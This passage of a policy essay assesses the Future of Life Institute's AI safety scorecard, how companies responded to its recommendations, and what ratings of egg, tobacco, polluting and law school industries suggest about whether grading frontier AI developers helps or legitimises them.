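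The index has also become less explicit about pausing. "Conditional pauses" was one of the 42 indicators in 2024. FLI then adopted four broader indicators for safety frameworks (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks), and no later edition has an indicator specifically for pausing. Reviewers can still mark a company down for a weak pledge to pause, and some probably did, but the scorecard doesn't show this separately.

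A pledge that depends on what competitors do has the same weakness as a ranking, because each company measures its precautions against its rivals' instead of against the danger.

Whether a company should pause alone depends on which version of the three-developer example is closest to reality. If the risks are independent, the total risk falls from 49.6% to 44% when the safest developer stops. Suppose instead that only the first developer to finish matters, and the safest had an 80% chance of finishing first. If it stops and the other two are equally likely to finish first, the total risk rises from 13% to 25%. Anthropic's defenders can reasonably cite the second result, but it assumes that a pause by the leading company wouldn't slow anyone else down or persuade a government to act. Those effects are much of the reason for pausing publicly.

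### Whether companies followed the advice

FLI has given companies specific recommendations since 2025, so it is possible to check what they did next.

| Recommendation | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta should publish their whistleblowing policies (July 2025) | Anthropic had. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared only some information. xAI had published nothing |
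| Z.ai should publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul (July 2025) | It hadn't |
| Every company should publish a concrete plan for controlling the very advanced AI it hopes to build (July 2025) | Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three |
| Meta should answer the survey (December 2025) | It had |
| Anthropic should replace vague danger thresholds with numbers (December 2025) | FLI repeated the recommendation |
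| OpenAI should lobby less against state safety laws (December 2025) | Reviewers still criticised its stance on such laws |

Of the changes the index may have helped cause, Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy is the most likely. FLI asked for it in July 2025. By December, Anthropic had described the policy in its survey answers and promised to publish it soon, and by July 2026 it had published it. The timing is consistent with the index having had an influence, and the survey gave Anthropic an occasion to make the promise. But FLI doesn't say why Anthropic published the policy, and one company out of four is a modest result.

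The Future of Life Institute told the other companies to follow OpenAI's example, but it says OpenAI published its policy only after journalists revealed the policy's highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company. This is better evidence that public pressure can change a company's practices, although the pressure came from a scandal.

The survey has made companies disclose information. Google DeepMind's answers in December 2025 included details of its whistleblowing policy, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had used models widely inside the company before external testers had finished. Outsiders can use this information even if they ignore the grades. FLI also lists answering the survey as one of a company's improvements, which is less impressive because the index is then partly measuring the company's interest in taking part.

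The ranking may or may not have contributed to Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place. Reviewers noticed that the company's attitude towards the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. The new leaders might care more than their predecessors did about a bad grade, or just about the risks.

No company appears to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice because of a scorecard. Tegmark says the survey is affecting discussions inside companies, and this could still be true because companies rarely explain their decisions this way. A current or former employee could confirm it by describing a decision that a scorecard influenced.

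The evidence is clearer that companies drop practices the index has praised. In July 2025 FLI praised Anthropic for running the only trials of whether its models helped people with dangerous biology, and for not training on users' data. By December Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest round of risk assessment and had started training on users' conversations by default. Anthropic still had the best score in every domain. Its grade for risk assessment had risen from a C+ to a B, and its overall score by 0.03. By July 2026 no company was running these trials on the main models FLI assessed.

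This is what one would expect if a leader could relax its practices without losing its rank. It doesn't prove that this is why Anthropic did so, since the company may have had scientific or commercial reasons and never thought about the index. But the ranking gave Anthropic no incentive to keep either practice.

### Looking good and being good

Public pressure could also make companies worse at safety if they respond by working on whatever looks good to outsiders. Some of the most useful research on controlling AI is technical and hard to explain to the public. A company worried about its reputation might move people from that research to work that is easier to advertise or, in an extreme case, replace its safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. It might also avoid a helpful technique because campaigners have made it unpopular.

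This is a stronger objection to mass campaigns than to FLI's index, because expert reviewers are harder to impress than the general public. But experts can also steer companies wrong. One of FLI's reviewers argued in 2026 that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a company's main technical strategy because "detection is not prevention". FLI then advised Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as detection. A company that shifts its research to please the panel will become safer if the reviewer is right, but if the reviewer is wrong, its research will get worse and its grade may go up anyway.

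Visible practices can still be useful. A company that pays outsiders to find flaws in its models will learn about those flaws even if it started the scheme for publicity. An employee can use a published whistleblowing policy whatever the company's motive for publishing it. Visible practices are also the only ones that outsiders can check. Four companies had published their pledges, so FLI could report that the companies had weakened them.

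The difference shows when a practice becomes hard to follow. A whistleblowing policy is first seriously tested when an employee reports something that could delay a major release. A pledge to pause requires nothing of a company until its models get close to the danger threshold, and the four companies weakened or dropped their pledges as their models got closer to it.

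## What happened when other contested industries were rated

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index has no comparison group of ungraded companies, but researchers have had more evidence to work with in other industries. People who want to abolish animal farming object to more humane cages for much the same reason that AI abolitionists object to scorecards. A foundation funded by a cigarette company has ranked cigarette companies on reducing harm. Researchers have also studied what polluters and law schools did after being rated.

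These cases bear on the objection's fourth premise, that the staff, money and influence a good grade brings outweigh the pressure and information it supplies.

### Cage-free eggs and the end of farming

Gary Francione, a legal scholar, wants people to stop using animals and opposes campaigns to make farming gentler. Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022), in *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, describe two of Francione's arguments. First, people who hear about reforms may conclude that farmed animals are better off than they had thought, and so object less to farming. Second, the campaigns reinforce "the property paradigm", in which an animal's economic value comes before its interests.

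The same argument applies to "humane" labels on eggs, which are probably the closest thing in a supermarket to a safety grade. The labels identify some farms as better than others, but they may also lead shoppers to stop worrying about egg farming in general.

Some evidence fits this worry. In a 2017 survey, 75% of American adults said they usually bought animal products from humanely treated animals, although it is unclear whether reforms contributed to that belief. Harris and colleagues also cite some evidence that regulating the death penalty encouraged jurors to impose it by easing their anxiety and sense of responsibility. The jurors may be a better comparison for AI than the shoppers. Like a juror, an engineer with a job offer from Anthropic has a personal decision to make, and a good grade from an independent panel could make it easier to accept.

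Supporters of reform reply that each success makes the next more likely. More than a hundred companies have promised to buy only cage-free eggs. People who read about these promises may infer that others care about hens and that factory farming can be changed, which may make them more willing to oppose it.

Shopping data don't settle the matter. The economist Jayson Lusk studied egg sales in two California cities around the time of a ballot measure against battery cages. Media coverage of the measure seems to have increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced demand for other eggs. Harris and colleagues treat this as a sign of momentum. But Krystal C (2016), in *Welfare Reforms and Meat Consumption*, published by the advocacy group Mercy For Animals, adds that overall demand did not change. Shoppers had switched from one kind of egg to another, much as a customer might switch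 from ChatGPT to Claude. Francione could fairly say he expected this. Mercy For Animals' own experiment was more encouraging for reformers, because people who read about reforms were more likely than a control group to say they would eat fewer animal products.

Harris and colleagues tested the two views more directly. They recruited 1,520 American adults online and randomly assigned each one a short article about companies' promises to buy cage-free eggs, the use of battery cages, or traffic jams. Everyone then answered five questions about their opposition to animal farming, including whether they would support banning it, and others about their support for further reforms, such as better conditions for pigs. All answers were on seven-point scales.

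| Comparison | Opposition to animal farming | Support for further reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Reform article against traffic article | +0.14 (−0.07 to 0.35) | +0.19 (0.004 to 0.38) |
| Battery cage article against traffic article | +0.23 (0.03 to 0.44) | +0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) |
| Reform article against battery cage article | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.11) | −0.05 (−0.24 to 0.13) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The interval in the first row makes a fall of more than 0.07 points in opposition to farming unlikely, so the reform article almost certainly didn't do the damage that Francione predicts. It didn't clearly increase opposition either. It made people slightly more supportive of further reforms, which helps reformists but does little for people who want farming to end.

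People who read about cage-free promises were also less likely than the control group to think that farmed animals are treated well, so the article seems to have had the opposite effect to the one Francione expects. This may be because people who read about removing cages learn that most hens are still in them. A scorecard full of Ds and Fs could similarly alarm people who had assumed that someone was making AI companies act safely.

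The result for Francione's other mechanism was less clear. Compared with the battery cage article, the reform article may have strengthened the belief that animals exist for people to eat, and so weakened opposition to farming, but the effect was tiny and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.076).

One neutral article is a weak test of a theory about how years of labels and campaigns affect people. Harris and colleagues also designed the study to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, but the effects they found were smaller. The reform article's effect on opposition was 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.15 after they adjusted for differences between the groups. Participants did not see a ranking of egg producers, which would have been closer to FLI's index.

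The last row of the table may matter most to someone publishing a scorecard. When space is limited, reporting improvements can crowd out reporting how bad things are, and the plain description of battery cages did at least as well on both measures. FLI's findings about weakened pledges are the equivalent of that description, and a headline about which company ranked first leaves less room for them.

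Promises of a technical solution may reassure people more than reforms do. *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (Harris, 2020) found that people who learned about cultured meat and realistic plant-based substitutes became less opposed to animal farming than people who read about simpler plant-based foods. They may have felt that the problem would go away without their help. If people react to AI in the same way, news of a company's breakthrough in controlling its models could quiet opposition more than a C+ safety grade does.

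### The cigarette companies' index

In September 2017 Philip Morris International, the maker of Marlboro, put $80 million into a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, the first of twelve planned annual payments totaling $960 million. The foundation then commissioned the Tobacco Transformation Index, which ranks the world's 15 largest tobacco companies. According to its *Index Methodology*, the index ranks them on "relative progress towards industry transformation", which mainly means replacing cigarettes with less harmful products such as e-cigarettes.

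The Foundation for Smoke-Free World's *Stakeholder Consultation Report* lists "leveraging investor influence" first among the ways its tobacco index would reduce disease. Rossel (2020) wrote in the trade press article *Encouraging Transformation* that a good score could help a tobacco company attract new investors. AI abolitionists fear that approval will bring a company money, and the people behind this ranking were counting on that. Their plan makes sense if the money goes into replacing cigarettes, but much less sense if a company can use it to sell more of all its products.

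Swedish Match and Philip Morris International received the highest marks in the first edition, published in 2020, according to TobaccoIntelligence's *How much are tobacco companies really doing to support harm reduction?*. China Tobacco came last. Tobacco Asia reported that the same two companies came first and second in 2022. Philip Morris International paid for the ranking, which makes its high marks look bad, but it had also invested heavily in alternatives to cigarettes, so an honest ranking of the same thing might have given the same result. The company may have benefited more from the ranking measuring something it was already good at.

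The most detailed criticism comes from Tobacco Tactics, a website run by tobacco-control researchers. Its *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s Tobacco Transformation Index* shows how closely the companies were involved. The foundation originally said it would not consult industry employees about making the index, but companies were later able to comment on its design and methodology and check the data behind their scores. Swedish Match asked the designers to class Swedish snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, as a reduced-risk product, and the published methodology did so. The three companies that supplied extra data in follow-up calls took the top three places.

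The scoring has some of the same problems as averaging in AI scorecards. In the sales category, the volume of high-risk products a company sold counted for 5% of the category score, while the ratio of reduced-risk to high-risk sales counted for 45%. If a company went from selling 100 billion cigarettes and 10 billion units of something safer to selling 105 billion and 20 billion, its ratio would nearly double even though it was selling more cigarettes.

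The six publicly traded multinationals took the top six places in the 2020 overall ranking despite scoring poorly on sales of the most dangerous products. Tobacco Tactics attributes this to points for following corporate sustainability frameworks and for large research budgets. More than a third of the 35 indicators measured only commitment or transparency. A company could earn credit for reporting violations of its own marketing rules, or for disclosing its lobbying positions even if it lobbied against measures that reduce smoking.

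The foundation responded to the charge that it was advertising cigarette companies by saying that a ranking from "bad" to "less bad" would stop the companies from using the index for promotion. Tobacco Tactics was unconvinced, because the finished report looked like a scorecard and the index's own advisory panel called it one. It concluded that the index "legitimises tobacco companies’ efforts to portray themselves as responsible corporate citizens".

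This is a reasonable inference from the index's design, but Tobacco Tactics has no data on what investors or smokers thought before and after seeing the ranking. There is also little evidence that the index changed cigarette companies. The News International reported that the ranked companies' cigarette sales fell from 4.9 trillion to 4.8 trillion between 2017 and 2019, before the first edition. Two years after that edition, smoked products still made up about 95% of what the companies sold, and Tobacco Reporter's *Transformation Index Finds ‘Differentiated’ THR Progress* described their progress as limited. Two years is a short time to transform an industry, and nobody knows how sales would have changed without the index. A Tobacco Reporter columnist thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that ranking companies would reduce harm faster.

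The outside testers whom AI developers pay are a closer parallel than FLI's index, which no AI company set up. So is SaferAI's grading of a framework it had helped G42 write.

Tobacco's critics also had better alternatives to an index. High taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws reduce smoking, and Tobacco Tactics cites an estimate that such measures would mean 22 million fewer deaths by 2014. An index that distracts governments from these measures does clear harm. AI abolitionists would like a treaty to halt frontier development, but no government has tried one, so it is harder to say what a scorecard might be distracting people from.

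### What polluters did when investors could see their ratings

The best evidence that ratings change how companies behave comes from environmental ratings. KLD Research and Analytics rated American companies on their environmental record for investors who wanted to avoid the worst ones. It began covering about 1,000 of the largest listed companies in 2001 and 2,000 smaller ones in 2003. Because KLD chose companies by size, researchers could compare rated and unrated companies without worrying that the cleaner ones had volunteered.

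In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected poor ratings to have the most effect, especially on companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. They found that newly rated companies with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions more than unrated companies or companies with better ratings did. AI graders hope an F will similarly lead companies to improve their safety practices.

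Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, asked whether companies also respond to their competitors' ratings. They tracked how many pounds of toxic chemicals 252 companies reported releasing from 2000 to 2004. They identified each company's peers by comparing how companies described their products in official filings, then calculated the share of those peers that KLD rated.

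On average, rated companies cut their emissions more when more of their peers had ratings, but unrated companies showed no clear response (p = 0.60). The pattern depended on how strictly the government regulated the industry:

| Company's own rating | Effect of more rated peers, less regulated industry | Effect of more rated peers, highly regulated industry |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear effect | Lower emissions |
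| Good, mixed or neutral | Lower emissions | Lower emissions |
| None | No clear effect | Lower emissions |

Companies with poor ratings responded to their rated peers only in more competitive industries. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that policymakers shouldn't expect ratings to replace regulation, because a rating influences a company only if the company expects customers, competitors or regulators to react to it.

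This is moderately encouraging for AI scorecards. California and the European Union now regulate frontier developers to some extent, so a bad grade may have more effect in 2026 than it did in 2024. Grades might also influence developers that FLI leaves out. But Sharkey and Bromley also found that poorly rated companies in competitive industries emitted more than comparable unrated ones when an average share of their peers had ratings. They suggest these companies may have decided to put the market ahead of the environment. An AI company at the bottom of FLI's table could likewise decide to put the market ahead of safety.

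The size of the effects is uncertain. In one version of the analysis, each extra percentage point in the share of a company's peers that were rated went with a 6.6% fall in its emissions. A ten-point rise would then roughly halve the company's emissions, which seems too large to take literally. Unlike Chatterji and Toffel, Sharkey and Bromley found no significant difference between the cuts made by poorly rated and better-rated companies, so companies may have been responding to the attention rather than to a bad rating.

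Companies reported their own emissions and could have lied, but the law required the reports, and the government inspected sites and fined offenders. Sharkey and Bromley checked whether the apparent cuts were smaller in states with frequent inspections, where lying was riskier, and found no sign that they were. Nobody could run that check on AI companies' safety reports, because there are no comparable inspections.

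Many of the improvements were also cheap. One chemicals company told its shift supervisors to look for leaks every four hours, and other companies saved money by reusing chemicals they had been throwing away. An AI company could publish a whistleblowing policy at similarly low cost, but it could not pause a frontier model so cheaply. The pollution studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a grade could make a company give up something it badly wants to do.

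They also leave out the harm that most worries an abolitionist, which is that good ratings may help companies grow. Sharkey and Bromley adjusted for each company's sales, assets and number of employees, which is sensible for testing whether a company of a given size becomes cleaner. But if a good rating attracts investment and the company builds another factory, the adjustment would remove much of the extra pollution from the estimate. Under the fourth premise, the harm from such growth may outweigh the benefits.

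KLD listed companies' environmental "concerns" and "strengths" separately. In *How well do social ratings actually measure corporate social responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) judged the concerns to be fairly good summaries of past environmental performance, and Sharkey and Bromley note that the strengths were less accurate. If AI safety ratings are similar, readers should give more weight to FLI's finding that a company has no safety framework than to its praise for a detailed one.

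### Law schools and their numbers

American law schools at first denounced the rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. But applicants and employers liked having a simple way to compare schools, and schools that ignored the rankings risked losing their support. As the rankings became powerful, schools put effort into raising their positions, even where the benefit to students was doubtful. Sharkey and Bromley summarise these findings, which come from interviews the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder held with administrators, employers and former students.

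*Rating the Rankings*, published in Contexts, attributes much of this to the fact that the rankings are relative. One school can rise only if another falls, so each has a reason to spend heavily on its numbers, whether or not the spending improves education. For example, a school could offer scholarships to applicants with high test scores instead of those who need the money, which would raise its average score without improving its teaching. A review by the American Association of University Professors describes the picture in Espeland and Sauder's later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, as "fairly grim".

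Organisations apparently adapt to rankings even when they don't respect them. Mistral rejects FLI's standard, but if its customers began choosing AI suppliers by grade, it would probably have to care about its own. At present no AI company seems to depend on FLI's index as law schools came to depend on the magazine's ranking. This protects the companies from the worst distortions, but it also gives the index less power to improve them.

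Making AI rankings more powerful without a better measure would be a mistake. Law schools distorted their spending to improve their rankings, even on things that people can count, such as test scores. Control over AI systems that nobody has built yet is much harder to measure, so an AI company would have even more room to improve its score instead of its control.

The law school case shows how a ranking can come to define what "good" means. If "safe" came to mean "high in the index", an abolitionist would have a harder time explaining why the top company should stop developing frontier AI. But nobody in this case was trying to abolish law schools, so it can't show whether a ranking protects an activity from people who want it to end.

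### How much carries over to AI

| Case | Effect on what companies do | Effect on acceptance of the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free reforms | The experiment didn't cover companies | No clear change in opposition to farming, slightly more support for further reforms |
| Tobacco index | Little visible change, with no comparison group | Critics allege it, but nobody has measured it |
| Environmental ratings | Rated companies cut emissions more than unrated ones | Not studied |
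| Law school rankings | Schools worked on their numbers, with doubtful benefits | Not studied |

No single case covers both sides of the fourth premise. There is decent evidence that ratings can change companies, at least where the changes are cheap and somebody with power cares about the result. The evidence that publicising improvements makes people accept an industry is weak, and the one good experiment found no clear sign of it.

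It is also hard for a grader to put pressure on companies with low grades without rewarding those with high ones, because ratings mostly work by moving resources. Polluters worried about losing investors, and law schools worried about losing applicants. If FLI's grades become important enough to worry Mistral, more engineers and customers will presumably also choose Anthropic. A grader could perhaps avoid this by publishing only failures.

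Whether those rewards matter depends partly on whether anyone is likely to stop the industry. Suppose an industry has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and governments are going to shut it down in five years. The chance of a catastrophe before then is 9.6%. If scorecards cut the annual risk to 1.5% but make the industry respectable enough to survive for eight years, the chance rises to 11.4%. With these numbers, delaying the shutdown by more than about 20 months outweighs the benefit of the lower annual risk. But if governments were never going to shut the industry down, the scorecards would reduce the overall risk.

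Francione's argument has the same structure, and animal farming doesn't look close to abolition. Surveys had found that around 40% of Americans supported banning slaughterhouses. But Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming?* reports an experiment with 700 people in which support for such radical action was 7.9% when the survey presented arguments for and against. The majorities that Holly Elmore cites for PauseAI US's positions could shrink similarly once people hear the other side. Still, halting frontier AI would be a smaller sacrifice for most voters than giving up meat, and it would affect far fewer companies than ending animal farming would.

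The benefits of rating an industry also depend on the kind of harm involved. Cage-free reforms give hens more room whether or not animal farming ever ends, and a factory that fixes a leak poisons fewer people that year. Even someone who wants to abolish the industry can count those benefits. Grades that reduce some AI harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, also do some good right away. But better preparation for losing control of an AI system helps only if it prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened, and if it fails, people may not survive to improve the scorecard. Pollution researchers could compare ratings with the pounds of chemicals that companies released each year. AI graders have no comparable measure of extinction risk, so a scorecard could increase that risk for years without anyone being able to tell.
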